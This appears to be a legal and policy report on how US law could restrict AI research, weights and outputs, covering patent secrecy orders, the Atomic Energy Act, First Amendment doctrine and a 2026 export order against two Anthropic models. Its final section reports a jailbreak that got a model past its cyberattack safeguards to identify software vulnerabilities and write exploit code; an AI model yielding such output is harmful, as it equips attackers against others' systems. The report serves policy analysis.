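Only a patent application can trigger a secrecy order, but the order binds more people than the applicant. The criminal penalty applies to anyone who knows of the order and willfully discloses the invention. The applicant's engineers are bound even if they opposed filing. Withdrawing the application would probably not free them, because the order attaches to the invention. Someone who discovers the same method independently and doesn't know of the order commits no crime by publishing it.

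An American inventor cannot avoid these controls by filing only in another country, because an invention made in the United States needs a licence for foreign filing even if the inventor never files at home. The USPTO expects 6,948 petitions a year for quick licences with no corresponding US application. However, under the USPTO's regulations, defense agencies do not get to see applications for inventions made outside the United States, so a method devised in an American company's London laboratory would not go to them for review.

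Publishing first is the easiest way around the Act. US law lets inventors disclose an invention and still patent it if they file within a year. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, which overhauled patent law in 2013, widened the exceptions that allow this, making secrecy orders less effective. AI researchers often post a paper before anyone considers a patent. By the time an agency reads the application, the method may be in use around the world, and the owner can cite the paper in a petition to rescind the order. However, many other countries refuse to patent something already published.

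### What secrecy orders do to later research

During the Second World War, the USPTO placed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications in fields as varied as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. It rescinded nearly all of them at once when the war ended. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2023) used this sudden start and stop to study how compulsory secrecy affects invention.

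Gross found that companies that had received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected technology classes until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended. Secrecy also held back commercial use of the inventions and later work that built on them. But the program does seem to have achieved its purpose, as Gross concludes that it kept sensitive technology out of public view.

This is hard to apply to AI, mainly because Gross studied a total war, in which the orders ended together after a few years. Agencies today renew orders indefinitely in peacetime. Patent counts are also ambiguous, because a company that stopped patenting radar improvements may have stopped making them or may have kept them secret. Secrecy is the more likely response for AI companies, which already keep many of their methods as trade secrets. Many secrecy orders on AI patents would give them another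 reason to do so, and the government would then see less of their work than it does now.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied the peacetime Act in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023). They matched patents that had been under secrecy orders with similar patents that had not, and traced later inventions through citations and similarities in the text. Far fewer inventions followed from the secret ones, and the gap persisted after the orders ended. The comparison leaves out inventions that are still secret. The secret inventions may also have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. For example, a narrow military device may attract few imitators even when its patent is public.

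Both studies found that secrecy slows the people who would have built on an invention. The effect on AI would probably be smaller, since AI researchers learn at least as much from papers, shared code and colleagues who change jobs as from patents. An order on one company's application slows the field only until someone else finds and publishes the same idea.

### The constitutional doubt

A John Doe order forbids a private person to talk about her own idea before she has said anything. That makes it a prior restraint, which is presumptively unconstitutional. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) considered these orders especially open to a First Amendment challenge but knew of no such challenge. In 2026, Nestor found that inventors still rarely challenge secrecy orders in court, and that even fewer make constitutional arguments.

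Part of the reason is that there are few potential plaintiffs, about 15 new ones a year between 2020 and 2024. An inventor who sues while the order is in force also has to argue about an invention she is barred from describing in public, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege. If she waits until the order ends, she may no longer have standing, the legal right to bring the case, because she is free to speak again. Nestor thinks that closing off both routes may itself violate due process.

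The government publicly defends secrecy orders on security grounds. In 2025 the White House removed union rights from the USPTO's patent staff and justified this partly by their work on these orders. According to the fact sheet quoted in IPWatchdog's *Trump Order Bars USPTO Patents Employees from POPA Membership* (2025), that work is essential to keep inventions with military uses from falling "into enemy hands". This security concern explains why the government wants the power to issue secrecy orders, but it doesn't address the First Amendment objection.

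Government lawyers might defend a secrecy order by pointing to features of the Act itself. Nobody has to apply for a patent, and an inventor who would rather speak than keep the work secret can publish before filing. Someone who asks the government for a monopoly arguably accepts the conditions attached. The order covers technical details rather than opinions, and an agency has to justify it again every year. The owner can ask for permission to disclose, and Congress provided for compensation.

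Applicants don't know what they are agreeing to, which weakens the argument from choice. The standard application form mentions secrecy orders, but neither the form nor the regulation it cites explains what counts as a threat to national security, and the list that would explain it is classified. An engineer who files a patent application on a new way to train models can't find out beforehand whether she is risking her right to discuss it. A secrecy order also takes away more than the patent, because she could go to prison for presenting a method that she was free to present at any conference before she filed.

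Nestor accepts that the security threats are real and would keep the Act but amend it. Inventors would get better notice of which subjects are at risk, in exchange for losing some freedom to publish before filing. Courts would get better procedures for hearing cases while an order is in force. Inventors who could not bring a First Amendment claim during that time would keep the right to bring it after the order ends.

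## Could AI research be made secret from the moment it exists?

No current law makes AI research in general secret from the moment it exists, and only Congress could pass one. The closest model is the Atomic Energy Act, which covers nuclear information even if a private person works it out without government money and never applies for a patent. The Act may already cover an AI model that can produce nuclear weapon designs. Some researchers cite it as a precedent for restricting AI methods unrelated to nuclear weapons.

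### What the Atomic Energy Act makes secret

The Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material for energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

Congress first considered a narrower definition. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the 1946 Act would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. Lawmakers struggled to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 made them more cautious, so the final version covered nearly everything. The 1954 Act, which replaced it, kept almost the same definition.

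Unlike other information, which is open until an official classifies it, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until an official releases it. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't forbid working out such information, but it does forbid sharing it with people who lack authorization. A physicist without a clearance could legally design a bomb on paper but lose the right to keep her notes.

The Energy Department's 1998 regulations again required an official decision for private work. The secretary or deputy secretary had to determine, personally and in writing, that privately generated information was Restricted Data. The first such determination came in June 2001 and covered parts of a laser isotope-separation process that can be used to enrich uranium.

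The Energy Department can declassify Restricted Data once it judges that publication poses no "undue risk" to the common defense and security, and it must keep the whole category under review. It and the Defense Department can also jointly move data that mainly concerns the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, that data is still classified, but military staff can see it without the special nuclear clearance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* reported that in 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress for the power to move some weapon design information back to Restricted Data, because the law then made such transfers permanent.

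Someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States can go to prison for life, and someone who only has "reason to believe" the data will be used to injure the country faces up to ten years. The attorney general can ask a court for an injunction against anyone who "is about to" violate the Act, so the government can act before publication.

For decades the government restricted private nuclear research and publishing by asking companies and publishers to cooperate. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear program, asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to give up their private research on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium,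 and all four complied.

### The magazine that refused

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How we got it – why we're telling it". Morland had used public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees to work out a central idea in the design of the hydrogen bomb that was not widely known.

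The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop publication. According to Zhang and Henderson, it conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that the danger came from presenting concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On this view, a combination of public facts can be Restricted Data. Judge Robert Warren had some apprehension but accepted enough of the argument to grant a preliminary injunction, which blocked publication while the case continued.

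The injunction against the magazine could not stop other people from repeating Morland's research. In September 1979, before the appeals court had ruled, another Madison publication printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained essentially the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

No higher court decided whether the injunction was lawful or whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment, and one district judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts. Morland later compared the rule to a permanent gag order, according to Wikipedia's *Born secret*. The government had not taken any other private party to court over Restricted Data by the time Quist wrote his history.

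### Can an AI model be Restricted Data?

The government's theory about combining public facts matters more now that language models learn from enormous collections of public text and can combine what they have learned on request. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives a user instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it learned everything from public sources. If the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspects that a model can do this, they could subpoena its developer to examine the outputs.

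They go further with open models, whose weights anyone can download. If users can retrieve a weapon design from the weights, then the weights, or at least the part that encodes the design, might have been born secret during training. The developer can't rely on a filter to block dangerous answers because users can remove it. Publishing such weights would be much like publishing the design, and an injunction would help only before the release. Once thousands of people had copies, the government would be in the same position as after Hansen's letter.

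With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers and the company can filter what users see. Zhang and Henderson think that in this case perhaps only the outputs would be secret. This distinction is practical, but it makes the legal status of the weights depend on the software around them. If a filter fails, or a thief copies the weights, the same weights might become Restricted Data. If a closed model's weights were Restricted Data even without such a failure or theft, the company's own engineers would need clearances to work on the model.

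No court has ruled on this argument. It is strongest for a model that has memorized a design, and weaker for one that could use extensive physics knowledge to work out a design over many steps, perhaps with simulation software. The Act covers "data", and nobody treats a physicist's general competence as Restricted Data before she has written anything down. Zhang and Henderson recognize this difficulty and want the government to say when an AI system that does scientific research would fall under the Act.

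A developer commits a crime only if it also has the required state of mind. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren largely inferred the publisher's "reason to believe" from the harm the article could do. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could treat an AI company the same way, especially if the company had publicly warned that its models might soon help people build nuclear weapons. Anthropic published such a warning in October 2024. If these warnings can count against a company in court, its lawyers will want fewer of them, and the public will learn less about the risk.

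A company can't easily check whether its model has produced nuclear weapons information that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret. Employees without clearances may be unable to tell a working bomb design from a plausible but wrong one, and the people who can tell often learned how through classified work. Zhang and Henderson note that a handful of large companies can settle such questions informally with the government, while smaller developers have no clear process. They also think the Act may override state laws on nuclear risks from AI, leaving only the federal government to regulate them.

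They end up doubting that restricting information is the right approach. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, to show that the government needed to guard plutonium better. If AI models let many more people do what Phillips did, controlling the materials may protect the public better than controlling the designs.

Even on Zhang and Henderson's broadest reading, the Act covers only nuclear information. It would not cover a cheaper way to train models or a model that is extremely good at breaking into computers.

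### Proposals to restrict AI methods

The most detailed proposal to restrict AI methods is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current techniques. The treaty would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval for smaller runs above 10^22.

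Those limits would not last if researchers kept finding better methods. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would, in a little over four years, take fewer than 10^22, and anyone could then train it without approval. A single discovery can also cut the computation needed abruptly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven.

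Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This includes better training methods for general-purpose models, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and improvements in AI chips. An international body would classify this research as either controlled or prohibited, and scientists could pursue controlled research under monitoring. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and they would have to stop everyone in their territory from doing it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it didn't advance general capabilities.

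Article IX would have each country set up an agency to penalize violations and give researchers a secure way to report restricted discoveries they make by accident. The draft cites the Atomic Energy Act as precedent, but the two have different purposes. Under the Act, the US government continues its own weapons research and keeps the results secret. The draft treaty would stop governments from doing prohibited AI research too, and would open controlled research to international inspectors. The MIRI researchers call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think a halt would fail without it. They acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty.

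*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 possible measures that governments could use to check whether other governments are obeying restrictions on AI research. They include rewards for whistleblowers, auditors stationed inside AI companies, AI tools that check research code for banned methods, and review of controlled research before publication. The paper leaves open which research governments should ban, and it warns that some of the measures may prove undesirable.

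Small experiments are the hardest to catch. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Scher also expects most people to obey a criminal ban, and gives an informal estimate, which Scher calls speculative, that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If that is even roughly right, a ban could slow the field greatly without catching every violator.

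### Did officials talk about classifying AI mathematics?

The best-known claim that the government considered such controls comes from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen met Biden administration officials in May 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that in July he and Horowitz cited President Joe Biden's AI policy as one reason they supported Trump.

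The story spread widely in December 2024, after Andreessen appeared on the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast. He said officials had told him that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same with the mathematics behind AI. The Free Press's episode page, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, discloses that Andreessen and his wife were early investors in Weiss's company. The Portal Wiki has a similar story, in which visitors tell the White House that it can't limit mathematics and the White House answers that it can.

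Horowitz later gave his own account of the exchange in an interview, *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026). He recalled telling an official, whom he did not name, that AI is mathematics, so regulating models means outlawing some mathematics. The official replied that the government could do that. "We did that in the '40s around nuclear physics", the official said, adding that some of the work was still classified. Horowitz said he didn't know which physics the official meant.

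If Horowitz remembers correctly, the official made a claim about what the government could do, which is weaker than the "plans to classify AI progress" the interviewer described. Other officials may also have said more to Andreessen. TechCrunch pointed out that nobody knows whom he met or how the others remember the conversation, and that the administration's public measures were much milder.

No official appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the remark. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had been in meetings with the administration and never heard of a plan to let only a few companies build AI, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen’s description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. That disputes a different part of Andreessen's account and doesn't settle whether anyone talked about classification. When the story resurfaced in March 2026, Trump's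 AI adviser David Sacks called it "True", according to MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026). Sacks did not work for the Biden administration, so his comment is not independent evidence.

### Why Congress would have to act

The power the official reportedly had in mind comes from an act of Congress, the Atomic Energy Act, which lists the subjects it covers. AI is not among them. A new executive order on classification would not bind private researchers either. Mark and Scher see the Act as a model for a law Congress could pass.

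The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran into this limit in the late 1970s, when it wanted to keep terrorists from getting private companies' plans for guarding nuclear plants. The executive order on classification covered only government programs, so the commission went to Congress, which added a section to the Atomic Energy Act in 1980. An early version would have let the commission withhold information whose disclosure "could" cause significant harm. *Security Classification of Information* recounts that lawmakers worried this required no real evidence of danger, so they changed the test to whether disclosure could "reasonably be expected to" cause such harm. Congress would have to make similar choices about AI.

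A treaty would still require legislation. MIRI's draft leaves penalties to each country and requires governments to pass or amend laws. In the United States, Congress would have to define the crime before prosecutors could charge a researcher with publishing a training method. It would also have to choose the agency in charge, decide how information is removed from the secret category, and say whether companies could keep using methods invented by employees without security clearances. The law would then face a First Amendment challenge as a prior restraint.

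### How well the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear weapons depend on a few materials and kinds of device, which the law can name. Even so, the 1946 definition left scientists unsure what they could say. According to Wikipedia, some feared that publishing any research finding would break the law, and reformers urged the commission to issue detailed lists of what was not restricted. AI methods are harder to separate by purpose, because the same improvement in training can make a model better at tutoring children and at attacking computer networks. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 mainly as a way to translate text. An official applying MIRI's test that year would have had to foresee what the transformer would lead to. Congress could choose a narrower target that is easier to define, such as the weights of models with certain dangerous skills, but this would leave the methods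 for building such models unrestricted.

When Congress passed the 1946 Act, the government already held most of the detailed knowledge about building a bomb, because the Manhattan Project had produced it in secret. AI developed mostly in the open, and papers, code and model weights are already on computers around the world, so a born-secret law could realistically cover only new discoveries. Such a law might also alert rivals to important research when papers on it stopped appearing. In 1940 and 1941, American journals had so few articles on the atomic nucleus that a Russian physicist concluded the United States had made the subject secret. Leading AI companies already withhold many of their methods, so rivals would be less likely to notice if those companies stopped publishing than if universities did.

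The government has cleared and supervised workforces far larger than the technical staff of the top AI companies. The MIRI draft puts that staff at around 5,000 and suggests that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier progress. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, so restricted ideas could arise far from the supervised companies. AI systems also now do part of the research. Scher notes that they are easier to copy and hide than human experts, although monitoring them raises fewer legal objections. Under a born-secret rule, someone's AI agent could produce a restricted method overnight and send it to colleagues before anyone had read it.

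Foreign research limits what an American secrecy law could achieve. Nuclear secrecy evidently hindered at least some countries seeking weapons. The United States declassified a great deal of nuclear information between 1955 and 1978, and Quist writes that some of it helped other countries toward nuclear weapons more than officials had expected. Horowitz's argument that nuclear secrecy accomplished nothing, because Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design anyway, is therefore too strong. With AI, other countries have less catching up to do. The MIRI researchers estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A secrecy law would let American companies keep working, so it might preserve their lead for longer, but it would not stop Chinese researchers from making the same discoveries and publishing them.

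The two histories differ most in civilian use. No nuclear power industry existed in 1946, so Congress could impose near-total secrecy without shutting down anyone's business. It loosened the rules in 1954 because companies wanted to build reactors, and from 1955 the commission gave businesses permits to see Restricted Data with civilian uses. The National Interest (2025) draws on that period to argue that AI needs clear, centralized rules that encourage commercial development. A born-secret AI law would apply to an existing industry whose products people use every day. Congress could copy the permit system, but then officials would decide which companies could work on frontier AI.

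In 1981, seven years after India tested a nuclear device, Congress let the Energy Department restrict certain nuclear information that had already been declassified. The department's regulations for this power exempt documents that have been widely distributed, for example to public or university libraries. A similar exemption would cover most published AI research.

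## Would the Constitution stop the government from blocking AI publications?

The Constitution would probably stop the government from blocking an AI paper that private researchers wrote without using government secrets, unless officials could prove that publication would cause grave harm almost immediately. It protects computer code less firmly and may not protect model weights at all. No court is known to have ruled on a ban on publishing AI research or weights, so lawyers must reason from cases about newspapers, encryption software and 3D-printed guns.

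Those cases depend on the First Amendment, which bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Courts also apply it to the president and federal agencies.

### Why courts distrust bans before publication

A prior restraint blocks a publication before it appears, so it rests on a prediction of harm, and the public never sees what the government stopped. When the government instead prosecutes someone after publication, a jury can look at the publication and the harm it did. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order that had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper for its attacks on local officials. The majority wrote that the chief purpose of press freedom was to prevent prior restraints, but it allowed exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

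The government tried to use the national security exception in June 1971, after the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* began publishing from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court (1971) ruled six to three for the newspapers. Its short unsigned opinion repeated that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against its validity and concluded that the government had not overcome it, even though the study was classified.

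The Court did not define what would be enough. The test lawyers usually cite comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart thought the national interest required some of the documents to stay secret, but he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

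Other justices in the majority set even stricter standards. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea, and he rejected restraints based on "surmise or conjecture". He left open whether the government could suppress information in peacetime if it would set off a nuclear holocaust. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would not have allowed any injunction against publishing news.

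White was more sympathetic to the government. He stressed that Congress had not authorized the injunctions, which suggests that he might have accepted one under a narrow statute. He also warned that the newspapers could still be prosecuted after they published. One of the laws he cited makes it a crime to publish classified information about codes or communications intelligence. That law could apply to a leaked document about AI that the NSA uses to sort intercepted messages, so a reporter who defeated an injunction could still be prosecuted for publishing the document.

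### When computer code counts as speech

A research paper is plainly speech. Code is harder to classify because the same text can both explain an idea to a person and make a computer do something.

The best-known case began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department, which then controlled exports of encryption, refused to let him share the program or his paper about it. A district court ruled for Bernstein on both the program and the paper, according to Rozenshtein (2024) in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

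In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with Bernstein about source code, the human-readable text of a program. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It took no position on object code, the version that a computer runs.

The ruling in *Bernstein* doesn't bind any court today, though other judges have borrowed its reasoning. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it decided to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and the government settled before the rehearing.

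*Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds courts, but only in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website, which export rules restricted. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It left the export rules in place and told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. National security can justify such a rule, but the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural".

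Later rulings have given programmers less protection. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program made a computer do. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code at all (Krause, 2026). The company Defense Distributed had challenged a New Jersey law against giving unlicensed people files for 3D-printing guns. The court ruled that anyone who claims protection for code must show that the particular use of it communicates ideas. It said courts should consider the type of code, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. It upheld the dismissal because the company had not explained what its files communicated.

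Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when it shows further signs of expressiveness. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). If the justices take the case, their answer will affect AI code as well as gun files.

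### Mark and Scher's argument

Mark and Scher used the earlier code cases to work out which restrictions on AI would survive in court. Their argument about research runs as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably protects commercial AI research too.
2. It probably protects the algorithms that people write to train and run models, but not the weights.
3. A scheme that classified private research and stopped people from publishing it would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm.
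4. No agency has the power to create such a scheme, so Congress would have to pass a law.

Research has the strongest claim to First Amendment protection. Even Rozenshtein, who denies that model weights are generally speech, distinguishes them from academic research and source code. Mark and Scher suggest that courts might protect a company's research less than a university's. That may be too cautious, because although the Supreme Court gives commercial speech weaker protection, it has mostly limited that category to advertising and similar speech.

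Training code resembles Bernstein's program, since engineers read it, discuss it and learn from it. A researcher who posts her code so that others can check her paper would probably meet the Third Circuit's standard. The government could still restrict the code because of what it does, and courts have often accepted such restrictions. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, and the judge refused to dismiss the charges.

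### Are model weights speech?

Even an expert cannot read the billions of numbers in a large model's weights and tell what the model would output. Rozenshtein concludes that weights are mainly instructions to a machine, like object code, and that the government may generally restrict their distribution. He allows for some exceptions, for instance if a ban violated the rights of people who want to use the model, or if someone released weights to protest AI regulation.

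Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He argues that an AI system's algorithms are instructions, while its weights are data that represent a huge body of human writing. Developers choose that writing and decide how much each part counts, and the Supreme Court treats selecting and arranging other people's speech as expression. Like the weights, a digital photograph is an unreadable string of numbers until software decodes it. Paradis concludes that rules aimed at the weights of language models should face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

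The comparison with photographs shows that unreadability alone can't settle the question. But a photograph's file decodes into the picture its maker wanted people to see, while a language model can produce many texts that its developers never imagined. Under Krause's approach, much would depend on why someone released the weights. A university group that posts a small model so that others can study how it stores facts has a fair claim to protection, and a stronger one than a company that posts a large model mainly for people to run.

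A narrow safety rule might survive even if model weights count as speech. In the Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defended a California bill, later vetoed, that would have restricted the release of models with extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping create biological weapons. They argued that courts should apply intermediate scrutiny at most because the bill targeted what the weights do.

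### Could the government block what a model says?

The government could also order a company to stop its model from answering certain questions. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to consider whether a language model's output is speech was "not prepared" to decide at an early stage of the case. The parties then settled.

In *AI + 1A* (2026), Barthold bases First Amendment protection for AI outputs partly on their readers' rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold infers that people have a right to receive information whatever its source. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Salib argues that outputs are nobody's protected speech and belong in categories that the government can regulate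 more freely. Mark and Scher take a middle position, expecting courts to protect text that a person uses a model to produce, as an amplified form of that person's speech, but not to give the model rights of its own.

These writers disagree less about political censorship. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein accept that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. An order barring a chatbot from discussing public reports about an agency's use of AI would probably fail for the same reason. The government could much more easily defend an order barring the chatbot from giving instructions for a biological weapon.

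### Would catastrophic risk meet the test?

Mark and Scher favor restricting dangerous AI, but they doubt that courts would accept speculative risks, even of human extinction, as grounds for a prior restraint. When the government sued *The Progressive* over its hydrogen bomb article, everyone knew what the weapon could do. In September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power and warned that there might be none before a court had to rule.

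The result would depend on the particular paper as well as on how dangerous AI is in general. If a paper contained a working attack on an unfixed flaw in a common type of power-grid controller, criminals could use it the day it appeared, so the government might meet Stewart's test until operators had time to install a fix. A paper on training models at a tenth of the usual cost could eventually do far more damage, but only after other people had used the method to build a dangerous model and someone had misused it. A judge would have trouble calling that harm direct or immediate.

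Supporters of restrictions can reply that this test fails for knowledge that nobody can take back, because the method will have spread around the world by the time the harm is immediate. They can also point out that the judge in the *Progressive* case put more weight on how destructive a hydrogen bomb is than on how soon anyone could build one. But his ruling binds no other court, and it rested on a statute about nuclear weapons.

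Mark and Scher find more support for acting on future risks in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government bar a human rights group from training two designated terrorist organizations in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either one was about to attack the United States. The ruling helps the government show that preventing a future catastrophe is a compelling interest. However, the law in *Holder* covered only help coordinated with a terrorist group or given under its direction, which is different from publishing a paper for everyone.

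Congress could try to avoid the presumption against prior restraints by punishing publication afterwards. White's opinion suggests that a conviction might stand where an injunction would not. But a law against publishing on a particular subject would still restrict speech because of its content, so it would normally face strict scrutiny.

Mark and Scher think licensing the release of models would be easier to defend than classifying research. Courts allow some licensing of speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court, and the government has the burden of justifying a refusal. A rule that applies regardless of what the speech is about may not need all of these safeguards. But if officials refused licences under secret criteria, applicants could hardly know what standard they had failed to meet.

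Either scheme would need a statute. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to fill defense orders first and collect information from industry. Mark and Scher read the Act as a way to secure supplies, not to keep companies from releasing models or research. A clear statute would also strengthen the government's First Amendment case, because the lack of one counted against it in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case.

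### What the Constitution leaves to the government

People can sign away much of their freedom to publish, as Frank Snepp did when he agreed to let the CIA review his writing. An AI engineer who signs a similar agreement to work on a classified system can't count on the Pentagon Papers ruling to free her from it. The First Amendment also doesn't restrict private employers, so a company can require confidentiality from its staff and then agree with an agency to keep a result secret.

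The government can also withhold its own records. The First Amendment gives reporters no general right to see an agency's test results or the rules for its targeting software, so they have to rely on statutes such as FOIA. Stewart thought the executive should protect its secrets mainly through internal rules. If those rules fail and a document reaches a newspaper, the government must overcome the heavy presumption against blocking publication.

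Finally, officials can ask people not to publish. In 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission persuaded *Scientific American* to cut its hydrogen bomb article. Such a request is lawful if the publisher is really free to refuse. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles along with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban books, but distributors took its notices as threats and stopped selling the listed titles.

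The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. According to the complaint, she told one insurer that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if it cut ties with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize speech and try to persuade others to reject it, but they may not threaten to use government power to punish or suppress it. Courts look at the whole exchange, including the official's words, the official's power over the recipient, any mention of consequences and how the recipient understood the message.

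If an NSA official tells an AI company that a planned paper would expose a flaw in widely used software and asks for three months to fix it, the official is using persuasion. If the official adds that the company's export licences may depend on its answer, the request becomes coercion. The hardest case is an official who mentions no consequences but works for an agency that buys a great deal from the company. The company may agree because it finds the security argument convincing, because it fears losing the contracts, or for both reasons. A court would need evidence of a threat, and a company that wants to keep the agency's business has little reason to provide it.

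## How has the government restricted and reviewed AI models under unpublished rules?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that led the company to withdraw two AI models. Two months later the White House finished a framework for reviewing new models before release, showed it to selected companies and declined to publish it. Neither step stops anyone from publishing research, so both are harder to challenge as prior restraints than a publication ban would be. Much of what outsiders know about these steps comes from the companies involved or from reporters' unnamed sources.

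### The export order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to keep people from using it in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners that use it to defend computer systems.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities and suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It gave no details of the security concern. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company turned off both models for everyone within hours.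 Its older models stayed available.

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser. As *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, which Sacks said could make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused, and officials then used export controls as a last resort.

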